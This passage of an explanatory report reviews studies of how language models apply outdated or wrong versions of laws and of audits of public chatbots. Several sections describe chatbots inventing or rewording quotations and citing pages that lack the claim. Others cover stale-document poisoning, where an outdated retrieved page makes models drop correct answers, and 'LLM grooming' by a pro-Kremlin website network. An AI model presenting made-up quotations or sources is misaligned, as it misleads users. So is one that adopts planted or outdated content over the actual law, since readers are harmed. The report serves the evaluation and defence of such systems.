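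The researchers gave the first group to two models whose training ended before the amendments, and the second group to three newer models. Each model answered in four settings: from memory, with web search, and with two kinds of search through a collection of dated statutes. Both kinds used the date of the events in the question to discard versions not in force at that time. One then looked for provisions similar in meaning to the question, and the other had the model choose from the statute's table of contents. The results table gives the share of answers with a fully correct outcome, excluding the 84 questions on several provisions.

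| Model | Law needed | Memory | Web search | Dated statutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.1 | New | 40% | 47% | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | New | 24% | 63% | 83–87% |
| ChatGPT-5.2 | Old | 50% | 47% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Old | 35% | 64% | 79–81% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | Old | 37% | 40% | 44–50% |

The scores from memory should be read with care, because many of the questions have only two possible outcomes and a model can often be right by luck. The grading model found no fully correct reasoning in any answer from memory about the new amendments. But the models had been instructed to use only the legal texts provided and to decline if they had too little information, and in this setting they were given no texts. Claude Sonnet 3.7 declined 22 of the 115 questions, which was better than applying the old rule, while ChatGPT-5.1 never declined.

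Web search did not reliably fix the problem. On the questions about older law, models with web search scored 0.20 to 0.24 points higher (out of 1) for events after October 2014 than for earlier ones. No other setting showed a significant gap, which suggests that the search results favoured recent versions of the law.

Filtering by version helped much more, but even with the right statutes available, the models' reasoning about the new amendments was fully correct only about half the time. On the older questions that combined several provisions, it was fully correct in at most 37 percent of answers.

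### Knowing the rules but choosing the wrong law

Models can apply the wrong version of a law even when they know both versions and the rules for choosing between them. In *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected 51,956 Chinese civil judgments from 2022 to 2024. In half of them, the court applied the Civil Code, which took effect in 2021, and in the other half, the laws it replaced. For example, a court hearing a dispute in 2023 about a 2016 loan guarantee may have to use the earlier law.

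The researchers gave nine models the facts and the claim from samples of these cases, without the court's reasoning, and asked which provisions applied. They scored each answer as

score = provisions with the right version / all provisions named by the court or the model

All nine models scored above 0.70 on cases under the new law and below 0.25 on cases under the old law. In 69 to 94 percent of the errors, the models applied the Civil Code instead of an earlier law. Models also lost points for naming an extra provision, but this rule applied equally to both kinds of case.

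Lack of knowledge doesn't explain the gap. The models identified which of two statutes a provision came from 88 to 100 percent of the time, and they correctly answered more than 80 percent of 16 questions about when each version applies. Some models improved little with more reasoning. Claude Opus 4.6 scored between 0.01 and 0.03 on old-law cases at every level of reasoning effort.

Reminding the models to consider when the events took place and whether the law applies retroactively often worked better. The reminder didn't say which version of the law to use. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on old-law cases rose from about 0.14 to between 0.47 and 0.50, and GPT-5.4's rose from 0.24 to 0.42 at high reasoning effort. Claude Opus 4.6's score rose only to between 0.10 and 0.13. Many models apparently have the necessary knowledge but don't use it without a reminder.

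The AI Act will produce cases like these. A model that assesses in 2028 whether a company broke the law in March 2027 must not apply the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, because they had not yet taken effect.

Li, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LexKairos*, tested what eight models know about the dates of Chinese laws. Three of the nine tasks concern the laws themselves:

| Task | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 with reasoning | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning |
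|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give the date a version took effect | 79% | 81% | 88% | 86% |
| Name the version in force on a given date | 60% | 59% | 60% | 61% |
| Decide whether a version was in force on a given date | 67% | 91% | 64% | 93% |

Reasoning helped the models compare dates but not recall which version a date belonged to. Across all the models, about 85 percent of the errors in naming a version had the right statute but the wrong version label. GPT-5.4 usually left the label out. With reasoning, it did so less often but made up more labels, similar to the invented case citations in other legal tests. An answer about New York law that cites "the RAISE Act" without saying which version would also be leaving out the label.

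These results seem to conflict with the German ones, where models often applied law that was too old. *Can LLMs Time Travel?* (Fan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to reconcile them. In that study, models were asked to recite articles from 13 versions of Chinese statutes. All the models did best on versions from about 2021 and 2022, near the end of their training data, and worse on both earlier and later ones. A model may therefore favour whichever version was current when its training ended. It would then apply superseded law if the law has changed since, and law that is too new if the events happened long before.

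The training data of a model trained through the autumn of 2026 will include both dates for the AI Act's deadline, but far more mentions of the old one. The opposite mistake should become more common as pages about the new date accumulate.

### Searching through dated versions

A search can find the right article of a law but return the wrong version. Article 219 of France's tax code set the standard corporate tax rate at 33⅓ percent in 2018, 28 percent in 2020 and 25 percent from 2022. The versions have the same article number and nearly the same wording, so a similarity search can hardly distinguish them. New York's two versions of article 44-B also share a number, though their wording differs more.

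Cymbler, Guez and Fabre (2026), in *Temporal Misgrounding in Legal RAG*, collected 32,436 dated versions of French tax provisions and asked eleven models 209 questions about past rates and thresholds. The models averaged 3.0 percent correct from memory, 2.7 percent with a search of current law and 98.3 percent with a search of the dated versions.

The first two figures are low because the researchers kept only questions that no model had answered from memory in four attempts, and for 208 of the 209 questions the current text lacks the right answer. Most of the questions also name the article, which makes the search easier. The 98.3 percent still shows that models can read off the right value once they have the right version. The harder cases of Huang and colleagues need more than a date filter, since someone must first decide which event determines the applicable law and whether an exception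 lets the newer law apply.

Searching can also make a model less accurate if it returns the wrong version of a law. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) collects 317 cases in which official guidance, law, software or platform rules had changed. Models read a single outdated document on questions they had already answered correctly. With no instruction to trust the document, a Llama model abandoned 30 percent of its correct answers and a Qwen model abandoned 37 percent. When they were told to follow the document, the rates rose to 66 and 75 percent. GPT-5.5 abandoned 74 of 83 correct medical answers after reading outdated documents.

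The researchers then tested whether dates help. For 50 changes, they showed four models the same old document and varied only the question's stated date, so that the document was valid in one version and outdated in the other. Changing the date alone made little difference. When the prompt also stated when the old guidance stopped applying, Qwen2.5-72B switched to the current answer in all 50 cases, and Llama-3.1-70B in 47 or 50, depending on the format. Smaller models improved less.

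A model that reads an outdated page about the AI Act may need more than the label "Written in March 2026". A better label is "This deadline was replaced on 27 July 2026", though only someone who knows about the change can write it. Without such a label, an answer can match its source exactly and still be wrong about the law on the date in question, as *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (2026) warns. A check that only compares the answer with the cited page would miss the error.

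### Checking whether a document is current

A developer can have a second model, called a judge, check whether an answer cites a document that is still in force. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, November 2026) tested four judges on internet technical standards, whose publisher records which standard replaced which. The judges saw an answer that cited an old standard, along with summaries and dates of the old and new standards. When they were also given a correct record of replacements, they caught 47 or 48 of 48 outdated citations.

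The researchers then deleted half the replacements from the record, so it listed 24 outdated standards as in force. The table shows how many of those 24 each judge caught.

| Judge | No record | Incomplete record | Incomplete record, with a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 5 |

Every judge did worse with the incomplete record than with no record, although the judges still had both summaries. Changing "in force" to the accurate "no replacement recorded" didn't help them catch the replacements they had started to miss. Warning them that the record might omit replacements helped three of the judges catch these again, but their false alarms also returned. With the warning, GPT-5.5 flagged 8 of 48 older standards that a later document had only updated, as many as it had with no record.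 The judges seem to have gone back to their own reading instead of weighing it against the record.

Nobody has run this test on AI laws, and statutes are harder because lawmakers often amend one clause at a time. Eurlexa's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), for example, reproduces the original AI Act with a timeline that gives 2 August 2026 as the general application date. A judge that treated this timeline as complete would approve the old deadline for high-risk systems.

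### A careless author and an outdated page

The invented campaigner who dated SB 53 to March was already wrong when the claim was published, while someone who wrote in March 2026 that the high-risk rules would apply in August was right at the time. Both statements are false now, but only the first is evidence of how careful its author was.

The date of writing affects how much weight a statement deserves today. Let a be the chance that it was right when written, and u the chance that the law hasn't changed since. Ignoring the rare error that a later amendment makes true, the chance that the statement is right today is a × u, and its likelihood ratio is

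L = au / (1 − au)

Suppose a law firm gets 98 percent of dates right, its page is two years old, and there is a 70 percent chance that the date hasn't changed since then. The ratio L for the firm's page is then 2.2. For a campaigner who gets 80 percent of dates right but checked last week, L is 4. For a question about the law as it stood two years ago, the firm's page is far better, with an L of 49.

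A hundred more old pages would not help a reader tell whether lawmakers later changed the date, because pages written before a change would read the same whether or not it happened. If the reader puts the chance of no change at 70 percent, they can't be more than 70 percent sure that the date still holds, however many old pages agree on it.

The value of u depends on the particular law. *NitiBench+* (2026), a Thai benchmark, gives a rough sense of how much changes over a long period. Of its 1,670 questions based on decisions since 1949, 71 percent cite at least one provision that lawmakers have since amended or repealed, or that was already repealed at the time. A deadline that lawmakers are renegotiating is much more likely to change than an old definition. By the time the EU adopted the new AI Act dates in July 2026, anyone following the process knew that the August deadline was about to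 change.

A reader assessing an author's track record should therefore compare each statement with the law on the day it was written. The reader in the earlier example starts with counts of 8 right and 2 wrong and checks ten statements. If all ten were right when written but the amendment has since made four of them wrong, checking against today's law gives an expected accuracy of 0.70, while checking against the law at the time gives 0.90. Using today's law penalises authors on either side for writing before the amendment.

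If a campaign leaves the August deadline on its front page months after the change, it isn't maintaining the page, and readers should be warier of its other dates. A page first written after 27 July 2026 that gives the old deadline as current was wrong when it was written. Readers need the true date of writing to tell these cases apart, and a website that puts today's date on an old story hides it.

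## Audits of chatbots in public use

OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a document on how their models should behave, and both are relevant to what a chatbot should do when a search returns the campaign page about SB 53. Audits give some idea of what chatbots do in practice. In an audit, outsiders question the products people use and grade the answers.

### What developers ask of their models

Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Claude should treat web pages and documents as information to assess, and it isn't bound by instructions inside them. It may reasonably trust a well-established programming tool but should be sceptical of low-quality websites. Claude is also meant to express as much confidence as the evidence supports, and to be balanced on contested questions without inventing balance where the evidence is clear.

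OpenAI's Model Spec addresses many of the same issues. By default, a web page has no authority to give the model instructions. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe an October 2025 change under which a model may sometimes treat a tool's output as having implicit authority, if that fits what the user wants and avoids unintended side effects. The rule on authority can stop a campaign page from making a chatbot promote a petition, but it doesn't settle whether the chatbot should believe the state inspector exists. The Spec's principles about truthfulness apply to that question. They favour reliable sources and giving each view attention in proportion to the evidence.

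An update of 18 August 2026 clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises. A user who asks how many weeks before a launch to apply for the inspector's approval is relying on such a premise.

The constitution has the more direct warning about poor websites, and the Spec has the more direct guidance on mistaken questions. Both leave the model to weigh sources by its own judgement, with no procedure for comparing a campaign page with a statute. Neither excuses an error because of the cause it serves, so a trade association that invented an inspector should get the same treatment as a campaign group that did so. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Spec a "formal framework for model behavior", but the Spec sets targets as well as describing behaviour, and models can miss those targets.

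### The EBU and BBC study

The European Broadcasting Union's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) reports an audit in which 22 broadcasters from 18 countries graded chatbots' answers in 14 languages. The BBC and the Union, an alliance of public broadcasters, led the audit.

The organisers chose 30 questions that audiences had searched for, such as "Who is the Pope?", and favoured those on which most of the broadcasters had published something. They did not select for difficulty. Between 24 May and 10 June 2025, the broadcasters put the questions to the free versions of four chatbots and instructed them to use the broadcasters' own reporting where possible. Journalists then graded 2,709 answers without knowing which chatbot had written each one.

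Reviewers assessed the answers' accuracy, sourcing and context, whether they separated opinion from fact, and whether the chatbot had added its own opinions. Reviewers counted an issue as significant if it materially affected the answer. For accuracy, that meant an error that could materially mislead a reader.

| Chatbot | Any significant issue | Significant sourcing issue |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
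| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |
| All four | 45% | 31% |

Gemini accounts for much of the headline figure. Without it, about 34 percent of answers had a significant issue and 18 percent had a significant sourcing issue. An answer with a sourcing issue can still be true, because the category includes true statements with no link. Significant accuracy issues affected 20 percent of answers overall and 18 to 22 percent of each chatbot's answers, so Gemini was about as accurate as the others.

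In 54 percent of its answers, Gemini credited a broadcaster or other source in the text but linked to a different source or to none. The instruction to use a broadcaster's reporting may have caused some of these errors, and the EBU suggests that Gemini may have followed it only superficially. Few ordinary users add such an instruction, so they may see this fault less often.

Two chatbot errors about law resemble the imaginary inspector. Perplexity told Czech Radio that Czech law prohibits surrogacy, but the law neither prohibits nor permits it. Gemini told the BBC that buying disposable vapes would become illegal in Britain, but the change applied to selling and supplying them.

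Chatbots also produced faulty quotations when no campaigners were involved. Of the 1,053 answers that contained a direct quotation, 12 percent had a significant problem with it. Perplexity gave the BBC three quotations about a strike by refuse workers in Birmingham. Two appear to be invented, and Perplexity had reworded the third. An unsourced quotation in a campaigner's text, like the one in the campaign paragraph, could therefore have come from a chatbot.

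One-sided sources caused a different problem. Copilot took a politician's praise of NATO from an interview and presented it as fact. Half of Gemini's sources for an answer about the chipmaker Nvidia came from Nvidia, and the German broadcaster DW thought the answer read like a press release. The Finnish broadcaster Yle noticed that chatbots often presented think tanks, personal blogs and established news organisations side by side without indicating that their credibility differed. Chatbots showed a similar weakness in controlled tests of source discernment.

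The graders had an interest in the outcome. Public broadcasters want more control over how AI companies use their work, and one participant, CBC/Radio-Canada, is among the Canadian media organisations suing OpenAI. Hiding the chatbots' names kept graders from favouring one over another, but they could still have graded all of them harshly.

The results are also old. The study tested GPT-4o, which OpenAI removed from ChatGPT in February 2026. Between the BBC's first audit, in December 2024, and this one, the share of answers with a significant issue in the BBC's own sample had already fallen from 51 to 37 percent.

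### The Forum AI study

Forum AI, an organisation that evaluates chatbots' answers about the news, released a newer study in May 2026. According to The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026), Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about politics, healthcare, foreign affairs and other subjects. Nearly 36 percent of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error. Grok's rate was nearly 52 percent.

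Anchor Change's *Voters are using AI to fact-check*, a newsletter article by one of Forum AI's experts, describes how experts graded more than 12,500 answers, about as many as four chatbots would give if each answered 3,100 questions. An answer could fail for a factual error, a clear partisan lean or a citation of a foreign state-controlled outlet.

By that standard, 90 percent of the election answers failed. The newsletter's headline reports this as "The tools are wrong 90% of the time", but only 36 percent of the answers had a factual error. The other 54 percent failed only because of bias or choice of sources. The essays on the AI Impacts survey contain the same kind of mistake.

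Statement's *The Chatbots Reply to Their Critics* gives accuracy scores of 91.1 percent for ChatGPT, 75.4 percent for Gemini, 58.9 percent for Claude and 57.1 percent for Grok. The error rate was 26 percent on questions whose answers rarely change and 44 percent on breaking news. Questions about a state bill that a committee amended yesterday belong with breaking news, even if no newspaper has covered the amendment.

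Forum AI counted any factual error to reach its election figure of 36 percent. The EBU had earlier found significant accuracy issues in 20 percent of answers, but it counted only errors that could materially mislead. The higher figure therefore doesn't show that chatbots have got worse.

A chatbot can also search the web and still be wrong. Anthropic's *Election safeguards update* reports that two Claude models searched the web for 92 and 95 percent of more than 600 prompts about the midterms, and concludes that users consistently reach up-to-date information. But the test measured whether the models searched, while Forum AI's experts graded what the chatbots wrote.

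### Answers before and after a correction

Publishing a correction might change how chatbots answer questions about a campaigner's error that is already online. Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, began to test this in February 2026. Its reporters asked ChatGPT, Grok and several Gemini models a neutral question about a claim shortly before publishing a fact check of it, then asked again after publication.

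In the first five months, Full Fact recorded 39 major errors, 33 of them before publication and 6 after. Some entries cover several chatbots. Full Fact doesn't give the number of questions, so readers can't calculate an error rate from the count.

The fact checks often seemed to help. Three chatbots had treated a fake picture of a damaged Ryanair window as real, and all three corrected themselves. The two that had mistaken a Green Party campaign video for an election celebration also corrected themselves. Grok dropped its claim that preparations for a government office in Manchester had begun early, which it had based on an unrelated council notice about a lease. In several cases the new answer cited Full Fact's article.

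Other errors persisted. Two Gemini models still treated a fake image of Earth, supposedly taken on a Moon mission, as real, and Grok accepted two fake images or videos. Grok withdrew a quotation it had wrongly attributed to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but then denied that Mamdani was the mayor.

The corrections probably came through search, because some chatbots changed their answers within days and cited the new articles, whereas learning a fact in training requires a new or updated model. The evidence is only a handful of cases, and Full Fact had no comparison group of claims without a fact check. Some answers may have changed by chance, since a chatbot can answer the same question differently each time, or because other news outlets had debunked the claims in the meantime.

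OpenAI objected that Full Fact used a developer interface instead of ordinary ChatGPT, and supplied links to social media posts instead of the images themselves. Google objected that some of the models were out of date, and reported that the Gemini website "consistently debunked" the same claims. However, Google ran that check after Full Fact contacted it, so the result doesn't show how the website would have answered before the fact checks came out.

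The cases suggest that a page headed "SB 53 does not create a state inspector" could quickly change chatbots' answers if search engines find it, even if nothing is removed from training data. But Full Fact chooses widely shared claims, and fact-checkers may never address an error about a minor bill.

### Pro-Russian sites and thin coverage

The ratings company NewsGuard reported in March 2025 that chatbots repeated false claims from the Pravda network in 33 percent of answers. The network consists of about 150 pro-Kremlin websites. NewsGuard argued that the network's operators were flooding the web with text so that language models would absorb it, a tactic known as LLM grooming.

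Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues reached a different conclusion in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025). On 22 April 2025 they gave 13 prompts to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok, running each prompt four times in Manchester and four times in Bern. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5 percent) supported a false claim and 34 (8 percent) cited a Pravda site. Only four of those 34 used the site to support the claim. Of the other 30, two thirds warned that the claim was unverified or linked it to known disinformation, and the rest presented the site as one side of "conflicting reports".

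The citations depended on the type of prompt. Five prompts came from NewsGuard, five echoed obscure details from Pravda stories, and three concerned broad claims that reputable outlets had already debunked. The NewsGuard prompts produced 14 of the 34 citations, the prompts with obscure details produced 20, and the prompts about broad claims produced none. Alyukov and colleagues conclude that the main cause was a data void, meaning a subject on which good sources have published little. They argue that if grooming had worked, the citations would have appeared across all kinds of prompt.

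They also criticise NewsGuard for not releasing its full prompts or scoring rules, for using prompts designed to get past safety filters, and for counting answers that flagged a claim as false together with answers that endorsed it. These faults are serious and could explain much of the gap between 33 and 5 percent. But the academic study is small. It ran 13 prompts 32 times each on one day, which gives good information about those prompts but little about others.

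The two explanations are also compatible, because a propagandist gains most by writing where nobody else does. Alyukov and colleagues accept that someone can create a data void deliberately. Lawfare, a national security publication, describes how fringe outlets repeat a story until AI systems that summarise the web reinforce it.

One example from the EBU study fits the thin-coverage explanation less well. When asked why Ukraine's president doesn't wear suits, ChatGPT and Copilot both cited a site that the Czech army's secret service had linked to Russian disinformation, even though the subject had plenty of coverage elsewhere.

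Later audits still found that chatbots often repeated falsehoods. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports that 11 chatbots did so more than 28 percent of the time in January 2026. NewsGuard tested only ten false claims, all already spreading online, so the rate for everyday questions is probably much lower.

Search seems to be part of the cause. According to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025), NewsGuard's rate doubled in the year to August 2025, as chatbots gained access to the web and declined fewer questions. Refusals fell from 31 percent to zero, according to NewsGuard figures cited in the EBU report. If the questions chatbots used to decline were no harder than the rest, answering them would have raised the rate by a factor of about 1.45 (1/0.69). The rest of the increase must have come from those questions being harder or from chatbots giving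 worse answers, for example because a search returned a false page.

The Decoder reports that Microsoft's Copilot stopped quoting Pravda sites in March 2025 and then began citing the Pravda network's posts on VK, a Russian social network.

### Sincere campaigners and little-known bills

The thin-coverage explanation doesn't depend on anyone's motives, so it also applies to sincere advocacy. If the only readable page about a state bill comes from a campaign group, or from a company that opposes the bill, a search will probably return that page. The wording of a question can make this more likely. A user who asks when "the SB 53 inspector" reviews a model is using the campaign's phrase, and accurate pages have little reason to contain it because there is no inspector.

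Other parts of the Pravda case don't apply to claims about bills. A rumour about a secret laboratory may have no authoritative document to set against it, but a bill has an official text from the day a legislator introduces it. A little-known bill usually lacks a clear explanation, but a chatbot can still check a claimed requirement by reading the bill, even when no newspaper has covered it.

Developers can also block a known propaganda network with little loss, but blocking a careless campaign group would remove its sound arguments along with its errors. The chatbots that warned users about Pravda stories could draw on published reports about the network. Small campaigns and local trade groups usually have no such coverage, so chatbots are less likely to warn users about their mistakes.

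### Training errors and search errors

An audit records a question and an answer, which may not show where an error came from. The model may have learned a false claim in training, found it on a page, or misread a page that was correct. Some cases contain clues. Copilot's answer to a BBC question described a bird flu vaccine trial as under way in Oxford and cited a BBC article from 2006, which suggests that the search returned an old page. Gemini's answer in May 2025 treated Donald Trump's re-election as only a possibility, although the White House page it cited had the correct information. Outdated knowledge from training is the more likely cause of that error.

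Citations can't generally settle the matter, because chatbots sometimes link to pages that don't contain the claim. Yle's journalists called these "ceremonial citations". The selection of sources can also be a problem. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* reports that nearly all the cited sources were credible but that the mix leaned to the political left. It is unclear whether the lean came from the models, their search systems or the web as a whole.

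Separating the causes requires asking the same model the same question under different conditions:

| Search off | Search on | Only the correct legal text supplied | Likely problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Right | The search returned a misleading page |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | The model lacked the fact or had learned it wrongly, and the search didn't help |
| Wrong | Right | Right | The model lacked the fact or had learned it wrongly, and the search repaired the answer |
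| Right or wrong | Wrong | Wrong | The model misreads the law |

Each test needs several repetitions to allow for chance. Outsiders can run the tests most easily through a developer interface, but OpenAI has objected that this isn't the product people use. If they test the ordinary chatbot, they often can't see everything the search returned or control which model answers. The developers can do both.

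### Audits of answers about law

The AI Act benchmark by Virgolin and colleagues is partly an audit, since it graded some companies' assistants, but the AI Act has far more coverage than most state bills. Voting rules are more like state AI laws because they also vary by state and change. Before the 2026 midterms, States United's *AI and Elections* tested ChatGPT and Google's AI on common questions about registration, voting by mail and election dates. The answers had become more accurate but were still incomplete and inconsistent.

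Developers try to keep users away from unreliable pages about voting by directing them to reliable sources. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* describes a partnership with the nonprofit Democracy Works to show Americans reliable information about registration and polling places. Tech Policy Press' *How OpenAI, Google and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* reports that Anthropic's banners direct users to the same organisation, and that Google mentions direct links to official resources. For a question about SB 53, the equivalent would be a link to the legislature's copy of the law.

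An audit of answers about AI bills could borrow from all of these studies. It would cover famous and little-known bills, and include common errors from supporters and opponents in equal numbers. The auditors would ask about each error twice, once in neutral words and once in the words of the page that made it. Lawyers would grade the answers against the text in force on the day of the question, and record invented duties separately from wrong dates. If an error appeared only with the page's wording, the likely cause would be either the search or the model's acceptance of the premise. Repeating the question with search off would help to tell which.
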